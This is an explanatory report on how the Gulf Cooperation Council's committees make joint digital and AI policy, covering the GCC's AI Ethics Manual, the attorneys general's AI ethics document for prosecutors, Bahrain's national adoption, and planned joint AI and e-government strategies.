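# How the Gulf Cooperation Council coordinates digital and artificial intelligence policy

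## The bodies that make joint digital policy

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), formally the Cooperation Council for the Arab States of the Gulf, is a Riyadh-based bloc of six monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their heads of state signed its founding Charter in Abu Dhabi on 25 May 1981. Under the Charter, the members aim to coordinate and integrate "in all fields" and to write similar regulations on matters including trade, customs, health and public administration. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered this work mainly through committees responsible for putting government services online. The GCC's joint policy consists of manuals, frameworks and strategies that ministers approve together and each government applies as far as it chooses. The GCC has no AI treaty or common AI law.

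### The councils and the voting rule

The Middle East Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes the GCC as a hierarchy of three tiers. The top tier is the Supreme Council, made up of the six heads of state. It holds a regular session once a year, usually in December, sets general policy, and is the only body that can amend the Charter. The second is the Ministerial Council, made up of the six foreign ministers, which meets every quarter, proposes policies and prepares the Supreme Council's agenda. The third is the Secretariat General, the permanent staff in Riyadh, led by Secretary General Jasem Mohamed Albudaiwi. It writes studies, drafts agendas and decisions, and monitors what member states have done about earlier decisions.

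Each state has one vote. Under Articles 9 and 13 of the GCC Charter, a substantive decision in either council needs the unanimous approval of the states that attend and vote. Procedural matters and Ministerial Council recommendations need only a majority. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or four of the six. A single state can therefore block a substantive decision by voting against it, but not by staying away.

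Specialised committees, which sit outside the three tiers, do most of the digital work. Article 12 allows the Ministerial Council to refer any area of cooperation to technical or specialised committees for study and recommendations, and over time the GCC has set up ministerial committees for particular subjects. These are separate from the Ministerial Council, which consists only of foreign ministers. Each committee brings together the officials responsible for its subject in the member states. The Charter contains no voting rule for the specialised committees.

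### The Digital Government Committee

Most joint texts on AI pass through the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government, also called the Digital Government Committee. Who sits on it depends on how each country organises its administration. Oman and Qatar send their communications ministers. In Bahrain the interior minister chairs the national committee on information technology, so the chief of police, Tariq Hassan Al Hassan, chaired the Digital Government Committee's 2026 meeting on the minister's behalf, according to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *خلال ترؤسه الاجتماع العاشر للجنة الوزارية للحكومة الرقمية بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026).

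Official statements and Gulf newspapers, among them Oman Observer's *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics* and Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026), give these places and dates for the committee's last four meetings:

- 7th meeting: Muscat, 9 November 2023
- 8th meeting: Doha, 9 October 2024
- 9th meeting: Kuwait, 8 October 2025
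- 10th meeting: Bahrain, 29 October 2026

The yearly rhythm is recent. The ministers had held their 6th meeting in July 2020, more than three years before they met in Muscat, as Bahrain's iGA noted in *iGA CE Al Qaed Participates in 7th GCC eGovernment Ministerial Committee Meeting* (2023). (The iGA is the Information & eGovernment Authority, which runs Bahrain's digital government.)

Older documents use the name Ministerial Committee for eGovernment. It is unclear when the name changed, because two accounts of the same meeting in October 2025 differ. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, still wrote "e-Government", while Oman News Agency's *Oman Participates in GCC Ministerial Meetings on Communications, Postal Services, Digital Government* (2025) used "Digital Government". The change is better documented for the Executive Committee, the group of senior officials that prepares the ministers'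 decisions. Oman News Agency reported that the ministers approved its new name, the Executive Committee for Digital Government, at the 9th meeting. According to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*, the officials themselves had proposed "Digital Transformation Executive Committee" a few months earlier.

### The route of a proposal

A joint digital policy usually starts as one country's project. Qatar wrote the GCC's framework for digital accessibility, Bahrain led the work on the eGovernment strategy, and Oman proposed two frameworks on uses of AI. The Secretariat General can also start joint work, as it did with the AI team.

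Working teams of national officials do the detailed work under the Executive Committee. In 2024 there were four, covering joint electronic services, joint purchasing of software and hardware, AI and emerging technologies, and digital trust services. Digital trust services include tools such as electronic signatures, which let a user or an office prove its identity online. The teams send their minutes to the Executive Committee, where the heads of the national digital government bodies review them. Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, in *Qatar Hosts the 26th Meeting of the GCC e-Government Executive Committee Meeting* (2024), listed the minutes of all four teams among the papers before the committee that June.

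The Executive Committee can approve a text itself or recommend that the ministers do so. It approved Qatar's accessibility framework in Doha in June 2024, according to *Qatar hosts the 8th meeting of the Ministerial Committee for e-Government* (2024), from Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The ministers also approved it on 9 October, according to *iGA's Chief Executive, Mr. Mohammed Al-Qaed participates in the proceedings* (2024), from Bahrain's iGA. They also considered a temporary working group to monitor whether member states were applying the accessibility standards.

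Oman's AI frameworks went through the same process a year later. The Executive Committee discussed them in Kuwait on 26 May 2025 (Times of Oman, *Oman participates in GCC E-Government Executive Committee meeting*, 2025) and recommended them to the ministers, who adopted them in October.

The time between the officials' meeting and the ministers' meeting varies. In 2023, Bahrain's iGA reported the Executive Committee's meeting only eight days before the ministers met in Muscat (*Bahrain Reviews Guiding Strategy at 25th GCC eGovernment Executive Committee Meeting*, 2023). *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026), also from the iGA, describes officials preparing in May for the ministers' October meeting, more than five months later.

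The Secretariat General reports to the Executive Committee and the ministers on what has happened to the decisions each group made at its previous meeting. A separate ministerial committee follows up decisions on joint Gulf action across all subjects, and the GCC (2025) reported that the committee held its 26th meeting in Kuwait City in October 2025. The Charter requires the Secretariat General to monitor implementation but gives it no power to penalise a state that does nothing.

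Under Article 12 of the GCC Charter, decisions that promote or develop activities among the member states go to the Ministerial Council, which submits them with its recommendations to the Supreme Council. Read literally, this would cover almost everything the digital government ministers do. The GCC's outline of its structure describes a narrower rule, under which the Ministerial Council refers decisions that require the Supreme Council's approval. The clearest candidates for referral are general policy and laws that all six states must enact. Neither Qatar's ministry nor Bahrain's iGA mentioned any step after the ministers approved the accessibility framework in Doha.

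The digital government ministers also receive instructions from higher bodies, and these can cover subjects not closely related to online services. In Muscat, the ministers discussed decisions from the Ministerial Council's 153rd session on protecting religious and family values, and stressed the need to carry them out.

### The AI and emerging technologies team

The working team on AI dates from June 2021. The Secretariat General initiated it and the Digital Government Committee approved it, Albudaiwi said in a speech at a parliamentary forum in Abu Dhabi on 7 October 2025 (GCC, 2025).

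The Executive Committee held its 23rd meeting by videoconference on 20 June 2021, according to *Qatar Participates in 23rd GCC e-Government Executive Committee Meeting* (2021), from Qatar's Ministry of Transport. *Bahrain's Pandemic Response and Cloud-First Policy Highlighted* (2021), from Bahrain's iGA, lists a proposed task force on AI and emerging technologies among the items officials discussed there. But the ministers held no regular meeting between July 2020 and November 2023. Either they approved the team outside a meeting, or Albudaiwi reported the officials' decision and the ministers' as one.

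He gave the team three tasks: to support research and development among the GCC countries, to improve digital government services, and to create a flexible regulatory and legislative environment that can respond to future needs. The third task is worded ambitiously for a working team, because only the member states can legislate. The team can contribute only drafts and advice, which then have to pass the Executive Committee and the ministers.

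The results that Albudaiwi put first fit that reading. They were the Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use (the Ethics Manual) and Oman's two frameworks, one for AI in public services and the other for climate prediction and disaster management. He added that work was under way on a unified AI strategy. All of these are texts that advise governments, and he did not single out any joint research project. He credited the team with these texts, but much of their substance came from member states, since Bahrain had proposed the Ethics Manual and Oman the frameworks.

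The Daily Tribune reported that in May 2025 the Executive Committee approved a plan to turn its working teams into specialised technical committees, so the team's formal status may have changed.

### How the committees divide the work

The Digital Government Committee covers governments' own use of technology: online services, the shared network between administrations, joint software purchases and AI in public bodies. The Ministerial Committee for Post and Telecommunications, or Telecommunications Committee, covers telecommunications networks and the companies that run them, along with postal services and space. Its October 2025 agenda also included legislation to regulate internet applications and services, according to a speech by Albudaiwi (GCC, 2025).

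The two committees met on the same day in the same city in 2024 and again in 2025. Oman's minister, Said Al Maawali, led his country's delegation to both of the 2025 meetings. For a minister who attends both, the committees differ mainly in which items are on their agendas.

Cybersecurity used to fall partly under digital government. According to Bahrain's iGA, the ministers at the 2023 Muscat meeting approved a separate Ministerial Committee for Cybersecurity and the transfer to it of the responsibilities of the national computer security incident response teams and the working group on digital trust services. The Executive Committee was still discussing the transfer in June 2024, and the digital government ministers were still reviewing the digital trust group's minutes that October.

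The Cybersecurity Committee held its 5th meeting in Manama on 27 August 2026. The officials in charge of the national cybersecurity authorities attended, and the head of Bahrain's National Cybersecurity Centre chaired the meeting, according to the GCC (2026). So although the committee is called "ministerial", the participants are largely heads of agencies. They deal with the joint cybersecurity strategy, sharing information about threats, and common exercises. An AI question about attacks on networks would naturally go to them, and one about a chatbot in a government office would go to the digital government ministers. The two committees' responsibilities overlap, though. At the 10th meeting of the Digital Government Committee, Al Hassan spoke about using AI both to develop services and to strengthen cybersecurity.

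The GCC's attorneys general and public prosecutors work separately from these committees, on behalf of their own profession. In 2023 they adopted a document on AI ethics in the work of public prosecutors (the Prosecution Document).

Responsibility for the digital economy is more scattered. In October 2025 ministers dealt with it in existing committees rather than a separate one. The Telecommunications Committee reviewed the Secretariat General's plan for a partnership with Europe on the digital economy and innovation. According to MEA Tech Watch's *GCC Strengthens Strategic Partnership with Digital Cooperation Organization* (2025), it also met jointly with the Digital Government Committee, and Albudaiwi spoke there about the GCC's work with the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body that promotes the digital economy.

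The Secretariat General also works on digital policy. Albudaiwi and the DCO's secretary general signed a cooperation programme that runs through 2026. The Daily Tribune's *DCO and GCC Strengthen Regional Digital Cooperation with New Executive Program* lists digital government, AI ethics, cross-border data policy and the alignment of legislation among its topics. A company that wants to know who sets Gulf policy on a topic such as cross-border data would have to ask at least two committees, the Secretariat General and six governments.

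### Guiding documents and GCC laws

The word "guiding" (in Arabic, *istirshadi*), which recurs in the titles of the GCC's digital texts, means that a document advises the member states but does not bind them. When ministers approve a guiding document, they agree on its wording as the GCC's common recommendation. Each government may then copy it into national policy, adapt it, or not use it. News reports that ministers have "approved" or "adopted" an AI text are accurate, but readers may wrongly infer that the text is legally binding.

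The member states negotiate the common text of a GCC law, the Supreme Council adopts it, and each state must then enact it through its own legislative procedure. Unlike a European Union regulation, a GCC law does not take effect in a member state until that state enacts it, and courts and officials there apply the national law.

The Common Customs Law, an example from outside technology, sets shared rules for the customs union that the GCC launched in January 2003. The rules cover smuggling and how goods are declared, valued and cleared. Kuwait enacted the law as Law No. 10 of 2003 and Oman by Royal Decree 67/2003. A smuggler in Kuwait therefore faces a Kuwaiti penalty under rules that all six states share, whereas a ministry can ignore the Ethics Manual without breaking any GCC rule.

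Binding commitments between the states are difficult to enforce. If two members disagree about how to interpret or apply the Charter and the councils cannot settle the dispute, the Supreme Council may refer it to a Dispute Settlement Commission, which it forms anew for each case. The commission can only issue recommendations or opinions.

In his Abu Dhabi speech, Albudaiwi said "the absence of unified legislative standards" was one of the main remaining challenges for AI in the Gulf. A GCC law on AI would need a Supreme Council vote with no state against, and then all six states would have to enact it. A member state can draft a guiding manual and the ministers can approve it without either step.

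## Common guidance on the ethical use of AI

The GCC's common guidance on AI ethics is in two texts, which Bahrain drafted and which came out of meetings in Muscat in autumn 2023. The attorneys general and public prosecutors adopted the Prosecution Document on 16 October, and the digital government ministers dealt with the Ethics Manual on 9 November. The manual covers the development and use of AI across the GCC countries, while the Prosecution Document covers a single profession.

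### The Ethics Manual

Bahrain's iGA reported that the ministers on the committee approved the manual at the November meeting. Oman Observer, carrying a report from Oman's state news agency, wrote only that they "reviewed a raft of topics", including the manual.

The difference probably lies in the reporting, since the Omani report is cautious about other items too. In it, for example, the ministers study a request to transfer powers over cybersecurity, whereas in the Bahraini account they approve the transfer. Later statements also point to the manual's approval. In the Abu Dhabi speech published by the GCC General Secretariat (2025), Albudaiwi counted the manual among the results already achieved. According to Akhbar Al Khaleej, when Al Hassan chaired the committee's meeting in October 2026, he expressed pride in the approval of Bahrain's initiative for the manual, which he dated to 2023.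 The best date for the manual's adoption is therefore 9 November 2023, although only Bahrain's account of the meeting gives it explicitly.

The manual is short. According to the Government of Bahrain's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the national portal, it runs to 14 pages and sets out values and principles, with recommendations for applying each principle. Official summaries describe the values and principles but leave out the recommendations. The fullest is in iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). In that summary, AI should respect human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of the GCC countries. The manual also promotes regional cooperation, environmental protection and human well-being. Its core principles include:

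- preserving human autonomy
- making systems safe and reliable
- promoting justice and avoiding discrimination
- protecting privacy and keeping data secure

Directly after describing the manual, the Government of Bahrain lists eleven principles that guide the country's adoption of AI. They probably draw on the manual, since they overlap heavily with the iGA's summary. Some are more specific than the summary. For example, people should be able to understand an explanation of a system's results, and developers and users should take full responsibility for their ethical and legal obligations. Under the integrity principle, which is directly relevant to chatbots, AI should not fabricate facts or distort information in ways that may harm the public.

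The eleven principles are general, so officials have to work out much of how to apply them. One principle is that human judgment should remain central to every use of AI. A ministry could meet that by having an official sign each decision, or by having someone look over the system's results once a month.

### The Prosecution Document

Bahrain's attorney general set up a team to bring AI into the work of his office. The team's prosecutors and computing specialists drafted the document for prosecutors, which Bahrain then offered to the other states, according to The Daily Tribune's *GCC endorses Bahrain's ethical framework for AI*. A committee of assistant attorneys general recommended it on 25 September 2023, and the attorneys general adopted it three weeks later at their 15th meeting.

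Press reports got several details wrong. Zawya's *GCC attorneys general approve use of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Document* dates the meeting to 15 October, but the Prosecution Document gives 16 October. The text that the Secretariat General published has eight principles in nine articles, but Qatar News Agency's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023) mentions ten principles, and The Daily Tribune mentions 19 articles. Qatar News Agency reached ten by counting justice and fairness separately and adding confidentiality.

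The introduction describes the document as non-binding guidance for the member states, but the articles are worded like a regulation, and many of their sentences use the Arabic for "must".

Article 1 defines the terms. The "operator" is the body that uses an AI system in prosecution work, which in practice is the prosecution office. The "developer" is any institution that decides the system's purpose, or designs, develops or maintains it. An office that builds its own tool would be both. Each of the other eight articles covers one principle.

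| Article | Principle | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Justice and fairness | A prosecutor takes the decision. Developers and operators test data for bias, and staff quickly stop using a biased system. |
| 3 | Oversight | Staff do not blame the system for wrong decisions. Parties can challenge automated decisions, and someone is responsible for each stage. |
| 4 | Transparency | The office tells the parties when AI helped with a decision. They may ask for an explanation. |
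| 5 | Explainability | The office explains the data and algorithms in plain language as far as possible. The developer keeps technical records. |
| 6 | Security | Operators protect systems against attack, test a backup plan and keep data confidential. |
| 7 | Human values | Systems respect the rule of law, human rights and the values of society. |
| 8 | Sustainability | Operators limit energy use and measure environmental effects, including those of data centres. |
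| 9 | Privacy | Operators protect personal information and avoid surveillance that violates Gulf or international standards. |

Articles 2 to 5 matter most to a person facing a case because they govern how the office reaches a decision and what it tells that person. Articles 6 to 9 mostly cover how the office runs its systems.

Article 2 ties the use of AI to human rights as found in Islamic law, Gulf charters and the relevant international agreements. It also requires the office to check that the data it feeds into a system are not biased against groups on grounds of belief, sex or colour. This list omits nationality, which is significant in countries where foreign residents make up a large part of the population. The article's general protection of rights could still cover a foreign defendant.

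### A penal order prepared with AI

A penal order is a written decision that imposes a penalty, typically a fine for a minor offence, without a full trial. Article 4 lists penal orders as its first example of decisions that AI might help with, before penal settlements and reconciliation. Penal orders suit automation because they are numerous and follow a pattern. They also carry a particular risk because the defendant may never meet the person who decided the case.

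Suppose a prosecution office has a tool that reads police reports on minor traffic offences, compares them with past cases and proposes a fine. It proposes one for a driver, and a prosecutor signs the order. (In some legal systems a judge issues the order, and the document would then apply only to the prosecutor's part.)

Before the case, the office and the developer should have carried out "reasonable tests" of the data the tool relies on. Past fines are an obvious thing to check, because a tool that learns from them can repeat any unfairness in them. The document does not define a reasonable test or specify how often to repeat it.

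Article 2 gives the driver a right to a fair decision by a member of the prosecution, and the office may not force the driver to accept a decision made by the AI. So the prosecutor has to decide on the fine and cannot merely pass on the tool's figure. But the article offers no way to tell whether the prosecutor considered the fine or just signed the order. In an office with hundreds of orders to sign each day, the tool could end up setting the fines even though a prosecutor signs every order.

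Article 4 requires the office to tell the driver that it made the order with the help of AI. The driver may then ask for an explanation. The article does not specify whether the notice must be on the order itself or arrive before the deadline for objecting, so a driver could learn about the tool only after paying the fine, when an explanation would be of little use.

Article 5 also requires the office to describe the tool's data and algorithms, as far as possible and in non-technical language. A description such as "The system compares your case with earlier traffic cases" does not tell the driver why the fine was, for example, twice the usual amount. An office that takes Article 4 seriously would have to explain that too, and could do so only if the tool or the prosecutor had recorded the reasons.

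Article 3 calls for procedures that let the parties challenge automated decisions. It does not limit the grounds, so the driver could presumably dispute the amount, a fact that the tool misread in the police report, or the lack of any real human decision. The article makes more sense if it covers any order that AI helped to produce, even one signed by a prosecutor. The office might argue that a signed order is not automated, but Article 2 reserves every decision for a prosecutor, so that reading would defeat much of Article 3's purpose. The document creates no new court or appeal body, and national law would still determine where and when the driver had to object.

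Under Article 3, users of AI such as the office may not answer a complaint by blaming the software, and they must have procedures that identify who is responsible for each stage. Here that might mean the clerk who uploaded the police report, the company that maintains the tool and the prosecutor who signed. The developer must keep records of how the algorithms work, including charts of how the system reaches decisions, which could help to trace an error. But the document gives the driver no stated right to see these records and sets no consequences for the person responsible.

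If staff later noticed that the tool proposed higher fines for women than for men in similar cases, they would have to quickly stop using it. Article 2 makes this part of their training. The article does not require the office to reopen orders it had already issued, so the driver might never hear about the problem.

### Enforcement and the 2026 rules

The document as a whole has the same problem, because nobody is responsible for checking whether offices follow it. It provides for no outside audit of the systems and no penalty for ignoring the guidance. Prosecutors do not have to publish the results of their bias tests or report serious errors to a national authority or the GCC. The document also leaves unclear whether some uses are prohibited. Its definition of an AI system includes predictive models, which would cover a tool that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend, but no article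 deals specifically with such tools.

When the attorneys general met in Doha on 29 October 2024, Albudaiwi praised the document as one of their main achievements. Their agenda included seminars, exchange visits between inspection departments and an electronic platform for judicial cooperation. Qatar also presented its prosecution service's experience with AI. Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Chairs 16th Meeting of GCC Attorneys General and Public Prosecutors* (2024) mentions no review of how the member states had applied the document in its first year.

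In October 2024, Bahrain's attorney general proposed a unified "guiding law", or model law, on AI in prosecution work across the GCC, according to a presentation by Bahrain's Public Prosecution on its AI initiatives.

Two years later the attorneys general agreed on a further text, this one on using AI in prosecution work. Their assistants discussed rules for such use on 7 September 2026, according to Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Participates in 17th Meeting of GCC Assistant Attorneys General and Prosecutors* (2026). The attorneys general then adopted Bahrain's draft of the rules at their 18th meeting, held in Manama, Akhbar Al Khaleej reported. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad gave the date of the meeting as 14 October.

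The rules probably grew out of the 2024 proposal, and if so they are likely to be advisory too. The word "rules" does not mean they are binding, because the attorneys general cannot make a GCC law themselves.

### How Bahrain adopted the guidance

A national authority can turn the guidance into an instruction, as Bahrain's has done. Its attorney general, Ali Al-Buainain, issued Resolution No. 13 of 2024, which orders prosecutors to build the Prosecution Document into their work. They are therefore now under orders to tell defendants about the use of AI. The attorney general has authority only over Bahrain's public prosecution, although the Daily Tribune wrote that the resolution applied to public prosecutions "across the GCC". A resolution of this kind does not by itself give defendants a right to sue, and it does not fill the gaps in the document.

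The Ethics Manual took longer to enter national policy. On 27 July 2025, more than twenty months after the Muscat meeting, the iGA announced that it had launched a National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and adopted the manual. The policy has four "pillars": compliance with the law, the use and adoption of AI, public education, and cooperation at home and abroad. It applies to all government entities, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy*.

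It is less clear whether the policy makes the manual compulsory. According to the iGA's announcement, the policy emphasises compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law, the law on protecting state information and documents, the open data policy and the manual. This places the manual alongside two laws that Bahraini officials must obey, but elsewhere the announcement uses the weaker wording that the manual "complements" the policy. It mentions no penalties, inspections or deadline for ministries to make their systems comply. The practical measures it describes are training and workshops, especially in health, education and public services.

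On that evidence, Bahrain expects its ministries to follow the manual but has not made it legally binding. A ministry that ignored it would go against national policy, and its officials might have to answer to their superiors, which is more than the GCC can require.

The policy has eleven principles of its own, according to Middle East AI News. Many match those in the manual, including fairness, privacy and human decision-making. The policy's list also includes investment in advanced technology, the promotion of innovation and the protection of intellectual property, which are absent from the iGA's summary of the manual. The manual includes Islamic principles, Gulf identity and environmental protection, which are not among the policy's eleven headings. A Bahraini official planning a new AI service would therefore need to read both texts.

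The Government of Bahrain describes the policy as guidelines for both the public and private sectors, but the iGA's announcement addresses mainly officials, decision-makers and legislators. Binding rules for private companies would have to come from legislation, such as the existing data protection and cybercrime laws. The Shura Council, the appointed upper house of Bahrain's parliament, unanimously approved a 38-article AI bill in April 2024. The elected lower house was still reviewing it when the policy came out, according to Middle East AI News. Separately, the attorney general formed a committee from the prosecution, the judiciary, the justice ministry and the government's legal drafting office to study a national AI law. The committee has produced a preliminary structure for the law, according to Bahrain's Public Prosecution.

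### The other five members

Bahrain appears to be the only member state that has formally adopted the Ethics Manual. Because Bahrain also wrote the manual, its adoption is weak evidence that the manual can change policy in other states. The attorney general's resolution is similarly weak evidence, because it applied a text that his own staff had drafted.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia each have their own AI ethics principles, which Al-Khalifa (2024) covers in *FALQs*, a guide to Gulf AI regulation for the Law Library of Congress in the United States. The UAE AI Office's *AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines* dates from December 2022, almost a year before the ministers met in Muscat. It is part of a "self-governing" toolkit, and users bear the consequences of applying it. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia has seven principles, including fairness, security,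 transparency and accountability.

These lists have a lot in common with the GCC manual, but that is weak evidence of the manual's influence. The Emirati text came first, and fairness, transparency and accountability appear in most statements of AI ethics. Better evidence would be a ministry outside Bahrain citing the manual in its own rules, or changing how it used an AI system because of the manual.

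## Joint strategies for digital government and AI

The digital government ministers also work on strategies and frameworks, which deal more with joint projects than with ethical principles. The broadest is the guiding e-government strategy for 2024–2030. Senior officials have decided that the GCC's planned AI strategy will be part of it.

### The e-government strategy for 2024–2030

Bahrain led the drafting of the strategy, which follows one the GCC launched in 2014. By November 2023 officials had held two workshops on priorities. According to Bahrain's iGA, the workshops recommended that governments offer fewer apps and concentrate on the main ones, use online payments, and share experience.

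The ministers discussed the launch of the strategy at their 8th meeting, in Doha on 9 October 2024. Bahrain's iGA described the strategy's aim in general terms, as realigning the vision, goals and work plans with current trends and future challenges. The iGA did not mention a vote on the text. But Kuwait Times reported that in May 2025 the Executive Committee reviewed initiatives under the 2024–2030 strategy, so officials were treating it as current by then.

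Official statements refer to these initiatives without listing them. The joint projects that came before the same committees from 2023 to 2025 give some idea of the work, although the statements do not tie each one to the strategy:

- The GCC ePortal, a common website. The UAE has worked on its design and security.
- The GCC eGovernment network, which connects the national administrations. In 2023 the ministers agreed that credit data agencies with a central bank licence could join it, according to Bahrain's iGA.
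- A priority list of joint online services, which officials discussed in June 2024, according to iGA (2024).
- Joint purchasing of software. Talks with Microsoft had begun by November 2023, and in May 2025 officials recommended further negotiations with suppliers to cut costs.
- A digital government award, which the ministers decided in 2024 to hold every year.

Al Hassan, who chaired the ministers' October 2026 meeting in Manama, said the GCC should move from linking systems to offering connected services, Akhbar Al Khaleej reported. He also wanted governments to anticipate what people need before they ask. For example, an office might renew a disability benefit before the recipient applies. It would have to combine records from several bodies and predict who still qualifies, so even an ordinary e-government project can raise questions about AI and privacy.

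Bahrain's iGA credits the 2014 strategy with helping GCC countries rank highly in the United Nations' e-government survey. The rankings are weak evidence that the joint strategy helped, because each state was running its own digital programme at the same time. The UN index also counts telecommunications infrastructure and education levels, over which the Digital Government Committee has little influence.

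### Four common frameworks

The GCC has also produced four frameworks on narrower subjects.

| Framework | Prepared by | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Unified digital access | Qatar | Executive Committee, June 2024; Digital Government Committee, 9 October 2024 |
| Privacy of personal data | Unclear | Issued, but body and date unclear |
| Support for AI in public services | Oman | Digital Government Committee, 8 October 2025 |
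| AI for climate prediction and disaster management | Oman | Digital Government Committee, 8 October 2025 |

The digital access framework concerns whether everyone, including people with disabilities, can use a government website or app. Officials evaluated it in May 2025, seven months after the ministers approved it, according to Kuwait Times, which reported no findings.

Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms* reports that the GCC has issued the privacy framework, but does not say which body issued it or when. The article lists it between the digital access framework and the Ethics Manual, which both came from the Digital Government Committee, so that committee probably issued it too. This is a guess, because the article also covers railways, food safety and aviation. Albudaiwi named personal data protection as a remaining challenge in his Abu Dhabi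 speech of October 2025, so if the framework existed by then, he evidently did not think it had solved the problem.

Officials were already discussing the subjects of Oman's two frameworks in November 2023. Albudaiwi listed the frameworks as achievements a day before the ministers considered adopting them, so he was probably treating the officials' recommendation as effectively final.

Reports of the meetings name Oman's frameworks but do not describe what they require of ministries. On the same day, Oman's health ministry won the AI category of the digital government award for a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, at an early stage, according to Oman News Agency. A common framework could help another state adopt such a tool by setting out how to test it on local patients, who checks its results and how to protect the scans. The case for joint work is even stronger on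 climate and disasters, because storms cross borders and one country's measurements can improve a neighbour's forecast.

### The unified AI strategy

At a meeting in Kuwait on 26 May 2025, the Executive Committee approved the preparation of a unified Gulf strategy for AI. *Qatar Participates in the Meeting of the GCC E-Government Executive Committee* (2025), a statement from Qatar's communications ministry (MCIT), is dated 27 May and places the meeting "today". But Times of Oman had already reported the meeting on the evening of Monday 26 May, and Kuwait Times also gives Monday.

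The officials approved an initiative to write a strategy and gave Bahrain the lead, according to The Daily Tribune. The work was to include workshops and discussion groups with sectors that had already used AI successfully, including in game development. The strategy would serve as a guide within the broader digital government strategy, according to *UAE participates in the 27th meeting of the Executive Committee*, a statement on Zawya from the UAE's telecommunications and digital government regulator.

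Its place there is likely to limit what it covers. The officials responsible for it run government websites, networks and software contracts. They are well placed to plan for AI in public services, shared data and civil servant training, but much less so for computer chips, energy supply or the companies that develop AI. However, the plan to consult people who use AI in games suggests they were looking beyond government offices.

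Albudaiwi said in his October 2025 speech that work on the strategy was under way. The ministers discussed its initiatives the next day, according to Oman News Agency, so the drafters had probably moved from the general idea to specific proposals. The talks in Kuwait also covered ways to harmonise rules and policies for the safe use of AI within government, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar participates in GCC meeting of Ministerial Committee for Post and Telecommunications* (2025).

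The Executive Committee met again in May 2026. In its account of the meeting, Bahrain's iGA mentioned a workshop on a first report about applying the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but not the AI strategy. The Recommendation is a non-binding global text that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted in 2021.

It is unconfirmed whether the ministers adopted the AI strategy in Manama on 29 October 2026. Akhbar Al Khaleej reported that Al Hassan, in his remarks on AI there, expressed pride in the approval of a "Gulf guiding strategy". This phrase could refer to either the AI strategy or the e-government strategy. The context suggests he meant the AI strategy, but Bahrain had also led the e-government strategy, and he had just praised another past achievement, the Ethics Manual of 2023. Even if he meant the AI strategy, he may have been referring to the 2025 decision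 to prepare it.

Qatar's account of the meeting, which Gulf Times published, mentions joint projects, better services and the use of modern technologies, but no AI strategy. A minister who had just helped to adopt the GCC's first AI strategy would probably have mentioned it, although the account is brief and names no other joint document either. The last clearly documented stage is therefore the drafting in October 2025.

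In Manama, Al Hassan otherwise spoke about AI in general terms, calling it an opportunity and a challenge for governments and saying its use required frameworks and ethics.

### What a common strategy could add

All six member states already have a national AI strategy (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025, *AI Governance in the GCC States*). A GCC strategy would add little by repeating the national goals. It would be more useful if it addressed matters that no state can settle alone, above all services and data that cross borders.

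Credit data agencies, for example, may now join the GCC network. Suppose an agency in Oman receives a Kuwaiti applicant's record over the network, and a lender uses AI to turn it into a credit score. If the score is wrong, the applicant needs to know which country's rules apply, who must explain the score and who must correct the record. A common strategy could propose that the country where the lender operates should handle the complaint, but national regulators would still have to put that into practice.

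Governments that negotiate purchases jointly could also demand the same conditions for AI products, such as access to test results or a ban on training models with government data. A contract would make these conditions binding on suppliers, even though a guiding strategy is not binding on the governments. Reports of the software negotiations so far mention cost and scalability but no such safeguards.

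Rivalry between the members could limit how much they agree on. Albudaiwi said the GCC states had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI over the past few years and planned to raise this to hundreds of billions by 2030. The joint meetings in Kuwait presented the region as a future hub for digital technology, while the UAE's regulator wants the UAE to be a global hub. A state with that ambition may be willing to share a framework for flood forecasts but not its plans for attracting AI companies.

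### Soft regulation and its critics

Albous and colleagues compared one national AI strategy from each of the six member states, dating from 2018 to 2024. They also drew on privacy and cybersecurity laws, official statements, academic work and press reports. Their study covers developments up to January 2025, so it does not include the later decision to prepare a unified AI strategy.

The researchers coded the documents against a fixed list of themes and then reread them to find connections. They also identified the words distinctive of each strategy using a measure called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It multiplies a word's share of all the words in one document by the ratio of the total number of documents to the number that contain the word. With six strategies, a word that makes up 1% of one strategy scores 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 if it appears in no other, but only 0.01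 × 1 = 0.01 if it appears in all six.

These scores measure emphasis, since the researchers counted a term wherever it appeared, whether in a title, a description or a statement of what should happen. A strategy that often mentions privacy could therefore score highly for the word without containing any commitment to protect it.

The study explains how policy comes about using the Multiple Streams Framework, a theory in which policy changes when a recognised problem, a proposed solution and political support come together. Competing groups shape all three in Western democracies, but the researchers argue that in the Gulf, leaders shape them from the top through national plans such as the UAE Centennial 2071. If they are right, this may also help explain why joint policy moves slowly, since nobody at the GCC can direct all six member governments.

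The main finding is that the Gulf states practise "soft regulation", relying on national strategies and ethical principles rather than binding rules. All six also took part in UNESCO's recommendation and the UN General Assembly's 2024 AI principles, both non-binding, but none joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty of the same year. The six differ more in when they released their AI strategies. The UAE was one of the first countries to produce one, soon after Canada in 2017, while other Gulf states continued to release theirs until 2024.

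Albous and colleagues see advantages in flexible guidance. It can speed up the adoption of AI, and it lets each country adapt the rules to its own conditions. GCC ministers can also revise a guiding text at their next yearly meeting, much faster than the states could change a GCC law, which matters because AI changes so quickly.

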